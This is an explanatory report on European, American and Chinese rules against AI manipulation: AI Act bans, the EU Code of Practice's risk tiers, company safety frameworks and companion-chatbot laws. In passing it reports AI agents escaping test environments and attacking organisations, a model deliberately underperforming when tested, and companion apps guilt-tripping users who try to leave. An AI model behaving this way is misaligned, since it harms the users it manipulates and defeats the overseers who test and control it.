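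Article 5(1)(b) fits the case better. Over-indebtedness may count as a specific economic situation, the assistant exploited it, and the authority would not need to show deception or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. If the assistant gave every visitor the same midnight deadline, Article 5(1)(a) would apply instead, because the Commission wants authorities to go by the dominant aspect of a case, and this trick would not be aimed at debtors. Under either ban the authority would have to show significant harm, so the assistant could break the AI Act by telling the woman a lie to sell her the sofa, but not by telling her the same lie to sell her the cushion.

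### What the critics asked for

Several academics criticised these bans while the Act was still being negotiated, so their objections can be compared with the final text. In 2023, the legal scholar Tegan Cohen (not the Cohen who wrote *An Elusive Concept*) raised the problem of hidden, individual vulnerabilities. An app might detect that one man gambles whenever he has argued with his brother. This vulnerability is unrelated to his age, health or income, and he may not have noticed it himself.

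The Commission's draft of Article 5(1)(b) protected only groups defined by age or disability. The final text also mentions individual persons and adds social and economic situations. This does not help the gambler, because the Commission's guidelines still require the weakness to result from belonging to a listed group. Article 5(1)(a) might help him, since the Commission's examples of manipulative techniques include messages tailored to an individual's vulnerabilities. The final text and the guidelines therefore met the objection in part. An authority would still have to find out which weakness the system had detected, and the evidence would be in the company's records.

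Huixin Zhong, Eamonn O'Neill and Janina Hoffmann, in a paper for the 2024 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that the Act did not define the forbidden techniques, and it still does not. The guidelines supply definitions, and their examples should help a company designing a product. But they describe manipulative techniques as those that undermine free choice, which mostly restates the question. The European Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, which is hard to reconcile with its broad reading of "subliminal". The best defence of the open wording is that a closed list would soon be out of date.

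Matija Franklin, Philip Moreira Tomei and Rebecca Gorman proposed in 2023 that the Act protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour, because each affects the other. For example, a video service might gradually turn a casual viewer into someone who wants to do little but watch in the evening. Every night he does exactly what he wants, so no single decision looks distorted. The legislature did not adopt the proposal. The guidelines partly address the problem by counting interference with how people form opinions and beliefs, but an authority would still have to identify a decision the person would not otherwise have taken, and a significant harm that followed. One argument for leaving preferences out is that schools, friends and advertisements change what people want all the time, and it is not clear how a court would pick out the changes that ought to be illegal.

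The ban fits political persuasion particularly poorly. A chatbot that secretly worked to swing an election would affect beliefs and perhaps votes, but the main harms on the Commission's list are physical, psychological, financial and economic. The Commission treats harm to society mostly as something that can make those harms worse. The ban might therefore not cover such a campaign, even if every message were deceptive.

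The requirement of significant harm is also the hardest to prove. Psychological harm often builds up slowly, and people who come to depend on a chatbot may have been unhappy before they started using it. Experiments can show that a chatbot changes the average answer of a large group, but not which members would have answered differently without it. The guidelines make proof easier by accepting a plausible causal link and a reasonable likelihood of harm, so an authority could rely on good experiments before anyone is harmed. However, a company can respond that it took appropriate precautions. It can also cite its compliance with data protection and platform law, which the Future of Privacy Forum notes can help show compliance with these two bans.

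Without the harm requirement, the AI Act would forbid some useful products. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Its users feel some stress but suffer no significant harm. The requirement also means that a shop does not face the Act's heaviest fines merely for putting a fake countdown on its website. But it leaves most everyday manipulation to other laws.

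### Fines and enforcement so far

A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or, if its worldwide annual turnover is above €500 million, up to 7% of that turnover. National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that police product safety, enforce the bans. They can open a case on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. If a case crosses borders, the Commission can decide whether the practice is illegal, so that countries don't reach different conclusions about the same system.

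The fines became available on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to designate their authorities. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5(1)(a) or (b). Predictions of how regulators would handle a case like Nadia's therefore still rest on the guidelines.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It added AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to the EU's list of prohibited practices, and these bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new bans concern what AI systems generate and do not make it easier to act against a system that manipulates someone's decisions.

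### What other European laws already cover

Other EU laws apply alongside the AI Act, and some of them would help Nadia more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the shop to collect and use her data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and companies need consent for some personalised advertising. This might make it unlawful for the assistant to build a profile of her debts, but it doesn't deal directly with the lie about the stock.

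The Digital Services Act forbids "dark patterns", website designs that deceive or manipulate users. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that the ban applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and excludes practices that the GDPR or consumer law already covers. An online shop that sells only its own furniture is not a platform, so the ban does not apply to it.

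Consumer law is the most useful to her. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids businesses to mislead or pressure consumers in ways likely to make the average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise take. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time to rush the buyer. The directive has no threshold of significant harm, so the shop breaks it over the €15 cushion as well as the sofa. But it protects only consumers dealing with businesses, while the AI Act protects anyone, including a voter, a patient or an employee.

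### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission chose a regulation mainly because it wants to enforce some of these rules itself, which it can do only if they are directly applicable. It could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) explains that this power would be limited to practices that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, with two-thirds of the EU's population. National authorities would still handle local cases, such as a single shop in Lyon.

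Article 10 of the proposal would extend the ban on dark patterns from platforms to every business with an online interface. An annex lists ten practices that would always count as unfair, including false claims about availability, and the Commission could add more without going back to the legislature. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome this power but argue that it should also cover unfair practices offline.

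The proposal also describes vulnerability more broadly than the AI Act does. The current directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, while the new text would refer to disability, age, credulity or any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues read this as recognising that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. A recent bereavement could count, and perhaps severe loneliness. People with individual weaknesses would still be only partly protected. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the business must have been able to foresee the vulnerability, and authorities would judge the practice by its likely effect on an average member of the vulnerable group.

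The Commission's impact assessment preferred a general ban on personalised advertisements that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the proposal. Article 12 would forbid advertising based on profiling only where the business knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or where it uses sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Debt is not one of the GDPR's sensitive categories, so this article would not stop a lender from targeting Nadia, although the general ban on unfair practices might. A separate article would forbid harmful personalised prices when a business knows with reasonable certainty that a customer is vulnerable, but the business would not have to collect more data to find out.

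The proposal includes new rules for AI agents that conclude contracts for consumers. According to Jones Day, a business would have to ask customers at first use which contracts they want to confirm, for example all of them, only certain types or only those above a maximum price. If Nadia's assistant had been able to place orders for her, a price limit might have given her time to think, but she would not have learned from it that there were sixty sofas. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

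If the Digital Fairness Act conflicted with the AI Act, the GDPR or the Digital Services Act, those laws would prevail, according to Legal 500. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on the text. On 4 December 2026, Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) described the act as at the start of that process. The act would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the 2005 directive continues to apply until then.

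## What must developers of general-purpose models do about manipulation in Europe?

The furniture shop in Lyon probably pays a large developer for access to the model behind its sales assistant, and the AI Act gives that developer duties of its own. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which mostly means models trained with more than 10^25 operations. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models and the hardware they run on secure.

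These duties apply even if the model has never manipulated anyone, so a provider has to look for the danger in advance. The Act leaves open how to do this, so most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

### A voluntary code for a compulsory duty

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI code of practice* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies must comply with Article 55 either way. Those that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and the European Commission (2025) said it would focus its enforcement on whether they follow it. Providers that don't sign have to show compliance some other way.

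In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that deals with manipulation. Meta had announced in 2025 that it would not sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list.

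Many of the 21 are small companies that may have no model with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and suggested raising it or adding criteria based on what models can do. Raising the threshold alone would make things worse for manipulation, since small models can already be about as persuasive as much larger ones.

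### What the Code means by harmful manipulation

Every signatory with such a model has to assess four risks: attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Appendix 1.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It covers only manipulation aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The risk is that a model makes this possible, particularly in long conversations and where people do not know, or cannot reasonably detect, that they are being influenced.

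This definition is wider than the Article 5 ban on manipulative systems. Changing people's beliefs is enough, and nobody has to show significant harm to any one person. The definition also mentions damage to democratic processes, so a secret campaign to swing an election, which the ban might miss, is among the main things signatories have to assess. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) welcomed the reference to manipulation but objected that the rules for general-purpose AI still do not explicitly address the use of AI to influence elections.

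The definition is also narrower than the ban because it covers only manipulation that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It does not cover a swindler who uses a chatbot to talk one widow out of her savings, but it would cover a model that let swindlers do the same to 100,000 widows.

The Code does not explain what "distortion" means. A campaign that wins voters over with accurate evidence has not obviously distorted anything, yet persuasion is one of the methods the definition lists. The word "strategic" is also a problem, because if a model makes its users dependent on it and nobody planned this, the developer could argue that nothing strategic has happened. The developer might still have to assess the dependence, because the Code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks and gives public mental health as an example.

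The Code covers models that mislead their testers mainly under loss of control. It lists deception as one possible source of that risk, and its glossary gives the example of a model that notices it is being tested and deliberately does badly. Signatories therefore have to consider both ways manipulation connects with long-term risk, although they may do so in different parts of their assessment.

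### From a scenario to a release

A developer that has trained a model above the threshold and wants to sell access to it must have a framework, which is its general plan for assessing risks and deciding which ones are acceptable. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before the release and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

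The developer then works out how the harm could happen. In one scenario, a political consultancy uses the model to run 50,000 fake accounts that chat with voters for weeks before a referendum. In another, a foreign intelligence service uses it to win the trust of a defence minister's adviser. The Code requires "appropriate" scenarios but does not prescribe any.

The developer then has to run model evaluations that are at least state of the art. It might have the model argue with several thousand volunteers, as Google DeepMind did in its March 2026 study. It also has to match what the people in its scenarios could do. If the consultancy could fine-tune the model, or have it draft a dozen replies and send the most persuasive one, the developer has to try that too. Its testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because otherwise they might only measure how often the model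 refuses.

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. That is short for manipulation, because checking whether an effect lasts a month would take nearly all of it. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. If the developer looks early for qualified evaluators and finds none, it may go ahead without them, but it must treat its results as less certain.

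The developer uses all this to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, either in numbers or with a label such as "moderate". It then compares the model with its risk tiers, the capability levels defined in its framework. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The Code lets signatories use other criteria for most systemic risks if tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four risks that everyone must assess. Manipulation is one of those four, so the developer needs a measurable tier for it even if it thinks none makes sense.

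The developer also has to leave a safety margin. Suppose it has decided that the risk is unacceptable once a model shifts opinions by 15 points on a 100-point scale, and the tests show a shift of 13. The testers may have missed something, the model may improve with later training, and users may get around the filters. If the developer adds 3 points to allow for these possibilities, the result is 16, and it cannot proceed. These numbers are invented because the Code does not give any.

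The developer must now withhold the model or restrict it, add safeguards and assess it again. For example, it could train the model to refuse to pose as a voter, monitor for accounts that send thousands of political messages, or release it first to a few vetted customers. If it plans to publish the weights, it must consider that the consultancy could remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

When the developer releases the model, it sends the AI Office a Model Report that justifies why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which they no longer would be. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days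 later. Unlike a licensing system, the Code does not require the AI Office's approval before release.

The developer continues monitoring the model after release, perhaps by collecting complaints from users or watching social media for signs of the consultancy's accounts. It also has to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, the version with the fewest safeguards, and, if available, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. It may not sue or block evaluators who follow its rules for responsible disclosure, and it normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. Outside researchers could use this access to study conversations that last for months, which tests before release cannot cover.

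A developer must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days of learning that its model was involved, depending on the harm. It has 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to someone's mental health. Manipulation has no deadline of its own, and a developer that discovered the referendum campaign would have to report it as a serious incident only if the campaign led to one of the listed harms, most plausibly a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

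CSET considers the chapter much more rigorous than what companies were doing in 2025, but points out that companies still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. It thinks requiring them to set the criteria beforehand gives some protection, because they cannot simply relax the criteria when a release is due. This protection is limited, since a signatory can update its framework as long as it records what it changed and why. The public may learn little about any of this, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this as a significant limit on outside scrutiny.

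### Why tiers are harder to set for manipulation than for weapons

Signatories meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. At its third meeting, they discussed how to define realistic manipulation scenarios, such as ones involving chatbots, apps or widely spread AI-generated content, so that companies can design tests around them. They also considered combining companies' forecasts of when models will reach higher levels of capability. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* mentions no agreed scenario or threshold and describes the methods as needing further work. On 17 July 2026, the AI Office and the taskforce discussed how information about real-world use could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

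A tier for cyberattacks is easier to define than one for persuasion. OpenAI's "High" level, for instance, includes models that can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A tester can build such a target and see whether the model gets in. Persuasion has no comparable point of success. A model that shifts opinions by 10 points is more persuasive than one that shifts them by 8, but there is no obvious place between them to start a new tier.

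One way to choose a threshold is to start from the harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose this for misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. The same calculation works for some kinds of manipulation. If fraudsters make a million attempts a year, one in a thousand succeeds, and each success costs the victim €2,000, the expected harm is €2 million a year. If a model doubles the success rate, the harm rises to €4 million, and the extra €2 million is attributable to the model.

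For the referendum, the developer could count the messages but would struggle to estimate the resulting harm. Nobody knows how many votes an average shift in opinion changes several weeks later, and some of those votes may change because of a good argument, which is not a harm. There is also no agreed unit for the harm of a distorted referendum. The developer could still define a tier by how persuasive the model is, but it would have difficulty justifying why that level is safe.

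Comparing models with people does not solve the problem either. A tier such as "more persuasive than an elite debater" is clear and measurable, but commercial models have already passed it in written conversations. A signatory needs at least one tier that its model has not reached, so it may have to set one beyond any human performance that researchers have measured.

Thresholds are hard to set for weapons risks too. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a numerical threshold, even though companies have studied that risk for longer than they have studied manipulation and the harm is easier to count. But even a rough tier for manipulation would make a developer run the tests and explain its reasoning to the AI Office.

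### What the companies' own frameworks cover

The large developers had safety frameworks before the Code required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks and, according to Anterola and colleagues, found capability thresholds in nine. The companies chose which risks to include, and their choices about manipulation differ.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes further precautions. The new level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports. Version 3.1, published on 17 April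 2026, still lists manipulation as a misuse risk alongside weapons and cyberattacks, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

The words "systematically" and "substantially" can be interpreted in many ways, and Google DeepMind (2026) calls the level exploratory. In the company's own experiments, a model that used more manipulative cues was usually not much better at changing people's minds. A threshold based only on such cues could therefore restrict a model that is no more persuasive than others. Using only success at persuasion as the threshold could restrict a model that argues well and honestly.

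OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from late 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk, with a "Critical" level at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept three other categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anterola and colleagues still used this version in their July 2026 comparison.

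OpenAI said it excluded persuasion because its risk framework covers only severe harms of a specific kind. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

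In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing. He accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking the risk. He also objected that OpenAI did not even include persuasion in its "research categories", which cover possible severe risks that do not yet meet its criteria.

Experiments published since then show that persuasion is clearly measurable, so the measurability criterion is no reason to leave it out. But the effects were moderate and mostly faded within months, which makes it harder to call them severe or irreversible. An election result, however, stands even if voters later change their minds back. Research categories seem meant for cases like this, and OpenAI could have made persuasion one of them without claiming to know how dangerous it is.

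OpenAI has since signed the Code, so it has to assess manipulation anyway. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on harmful manipulation next to one on loss of control. The company can therefore treat manipulation as a systemic risk under the Code without restoring it to the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic does not appear to have a manipulation threshold in its main framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anterola and colleagues list cyberattacks, biological risk and automated AI research as the categories that the main companies track. This is only indirect evidence, because the list also omits manipulation for Google, which does have a level for it. They also report that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped its unfinished category for cyberattacks, although the company still tests for them. A company can thus keep measuring a capability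 without committing to act at a particular level. As a signatory of the Code, however, Anthropic has to define at least one tier for manipulation and decide what it will do if a model reaches it.

### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models itself and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A spokesman said in September that the Commission could also require companies to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The maximum fine for a provider is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is less than half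 the maximum for breaking the Article 5 bans.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August.) One set of questions covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

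On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

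Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission does not appear to have fined any provider under Article 55 so far.

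A case against either company would probably raise the question of whether the Act applies to models still in testing. Some legal experts think it covers only models on the market. A Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Code goes further, because signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's development and to continue developing it only if the risks are acceptable. But the Code is voluntary, and a court might not accept that promise as evidence of what the Act requires.

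None of the questions that officials or journalists have described is specifically about manipulation. Virkkunen said in October that the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Answers to the questions about independent evaluations could still reveal something about manipulation, since signatories normally need outside evaluators for that risk too.

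Three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have asked EU leaders to have the Code fully enforced. They argue in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU should be able to check those claims. An official with access to a model could check a claim about cyberattacks by rerunning the company's tests on a computer, but to check a claim about manipulation, the AI Office might have to recruit thousands of people and wait to see whether they change their minds. When the Code came out, the experts behind its safety chapter were already urging the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

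## What must companion chatbots and other human-like AI services do?

The European rules offer limited protection to lonely people who talk to AI companions, because loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under Article 5 of the AI Act, and the Code of Practice deals with manipulation of large populations and powerful people. California, New York and China have drawn up rules specifically for chatbots that act as a friend, partner or relative. More may follow, since American state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026 (Ambrose, 2026, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*).

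### Why simulated friendship gets its own rules

People grow attached to companion chatbots. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that users reported something like grief when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of posts in five Reddit communities, found that people's reactions to losing a companion depended partly on whom they held responsible and whether they thought the loss was permanent.

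Makers of companion apps also have a financial incentive to encourage attachment, because they earn from advertisements, subscriptions and in-app purchases and generally gain when users stay longer. An app that plays a girlfriend can keep someone talking by appealing to the relationship, which software without such a role cannot do.

American lawmakers worry most about minors. Megan Garcia, whose teenage son Sewell Setzer died by suicide after talking with a chatbot, testified in support of California's law. She had also sued the company behind the chatbot, claiming it used addictive design features, according to Senator Padilla's office.

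The same products may help some people. Earlier research by De Freitas and others found that companions can relieve loneliness. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools* cites a medical study in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 91.7% found the advice helpful. A ban would take away a source of advice that these users value, although finding the advice helpful doesn't show that their mental health improved.

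### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations. The company can tell from a goodbye when it is about to lose the user's attention.

To see how companion apps respond when users say goodbye, the researchers tested six popular ones 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of them classified the reply. They found no manipulation in Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. In the other five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one manipulative tactic, and the rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz.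 No human users took part in this test, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells".

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A friend might also say "You're leaving already?", so a stricter definition of manipulation would give a lower figure. Excluding this category would still leave at least 246 replies, or about one in four. Some of those implied that the companion would suffer without the user, and others described physically holding the user back.

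The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie gave each person one of six replies, chosen at random. After a neutral goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. The four other tactics, which included pleading and pretending to grab the user's arm, led to averages of between 0.93 and 1.59 more messages.

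The "one more thing" reply kept people in the conversation by making them curious, while the more forceful replies made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, including one who reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough".

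In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. This suggests that the trick does not depend on attachment. A travel-booking assistant could probably use it too, and rules that apply only to companions would not cover that.

Competition may not get rid of it either. A further 1,137 people looked at the replies and said how they would feel about the company. Pleading and grabbing made them much more inclined to quit the app and warn others. The curiosity hook, which was the most effective tactic, carried the least risk for the company because it had no detectable effect on their inclination to do either, although people did recognise it as somewhat manipulative.

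These results come from adults in a single paid session with a companion chatbot that was new to them, and the paper is still a working draft. An extra minute and a half of chat is at most a minor harm. Lawmakers are concerned with whether the same tactic, used every night for a year, makes a teenager dependent, which the study did not test.

### California and New York

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It leaves out customer service bots, most simple voice assistants and video game characters that can discuss only the game. An operator must:

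- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain and publish a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors
- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals it made and what protocols it uses

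If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexual images and direct encouragement to have sex. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, describes the bill as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", but an operator could follow every rule on this list while its chatbot sent messages begging users not to log off.

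New York passed a companion chatbot law, S3008C, in 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, 2025). It requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's second law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), it forbids operators to give minors a chatbot that flatters them, makes emotional appeals, claims a personal relationship with them, or presents itself as human or capable of emotion. The chatbot also may not encourage minors to keep conversations secret, and it may not use what they said about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier. Operators will need a way to estimate or check users' ages.

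S9051B uses the word "companion" but covers most chatbots that hold an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for some customer service, research and business tools. This definition handles the travel-booking problem better than California's does. It also means a homework helper could break the law by overpraising a 16-year-old's mediocre essay.

Oregon and Washington have passed laws that take effect on the same day. Just Security reports that, for minors, the laws restrict manipulative tactics, including reward loops and messages in which the chatbot acts as if it has been abandoned. These come closest to the replies that De Freitas and colleagues collected.

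### China's rules on human-like services

The Interim Measures, which five Chinese agencies issued on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They don't cover customer service, work assistants or educational tools unless those services also do this.

Unlike California, China regulates the relationship between user and chatbot, and does so for adults as well as children. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Article 8 forbids providers to indulge users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or to manipulate users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Article 10 forbids providers to make addiction, control of users' minds or the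 replacement of social contact a goal of the service. None of these prohibitions requires "significant harm", as the EU's ban does.

Providers must also tell every user that they are talking to AI and warn those who show signs of dependence. Every user must get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, according to the full text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, although Latham & Watkins link this reminder to dependent users. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. An earlier draft applied this exit rule only to "emotional companionship services", a term it did not define, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

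If a user appears to be at risk of suicide or about to suffer a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors are not allowed to have virtual partners or relatives, and those under 14 need a parent's consent to use other human-like services. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a restricted mode that lets parents receive alerts, block characters and limit spending.

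A provider must file a safety assessment before launching a service and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores have to check the filing. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's life or health has been harmed, but the authorities can also order a service to close.

In response to the rules, Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, and Qwen, with about 166 million, shut down user-built personas with roughly ten days' notice. Some users had modelled theirs on dead relatives. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed people to its separate companion app, Maoxiang. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy still relied mostly on users or guardians to turn on its restricted mode, and that smaller apps kept running. It also found that the safety assessment has no separate category for emotional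 dependence, the danger the rules were supposed to address.

The shutdowns probably hurt some of the people the rules were meant to protect. A longer wind-down, with time to save conversations and say goodbye, might have hurt them less. The Measures require notice before a service closes but set no minimum notice period.

### The GUARD Act and other federal bills

Congress has not passed a law on companion chatbots. The GUARD Act would ban them for anyone under 18, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026. The committee narrowed the original bill, as Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) describes. Its version would require companies to verify ages only for companion chatbots, and to tell users that the chatbot is not human once at the start of each conversation instead of every 30 minutes. Companies whose chatbots have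 sexually explicit conversations with children or push them towards self-harm would face criminal fines of $250,000 per offence. Chatbots could not pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers, even to adults.

As of early December 2026, the Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. There are also several competing bills. The SAFE KIDS Act, from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, mentions unhealthy emotional dependence among the dangers to children, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that Senators Kim and Husted want parental safeguards and a ban on romantic conversations with children.

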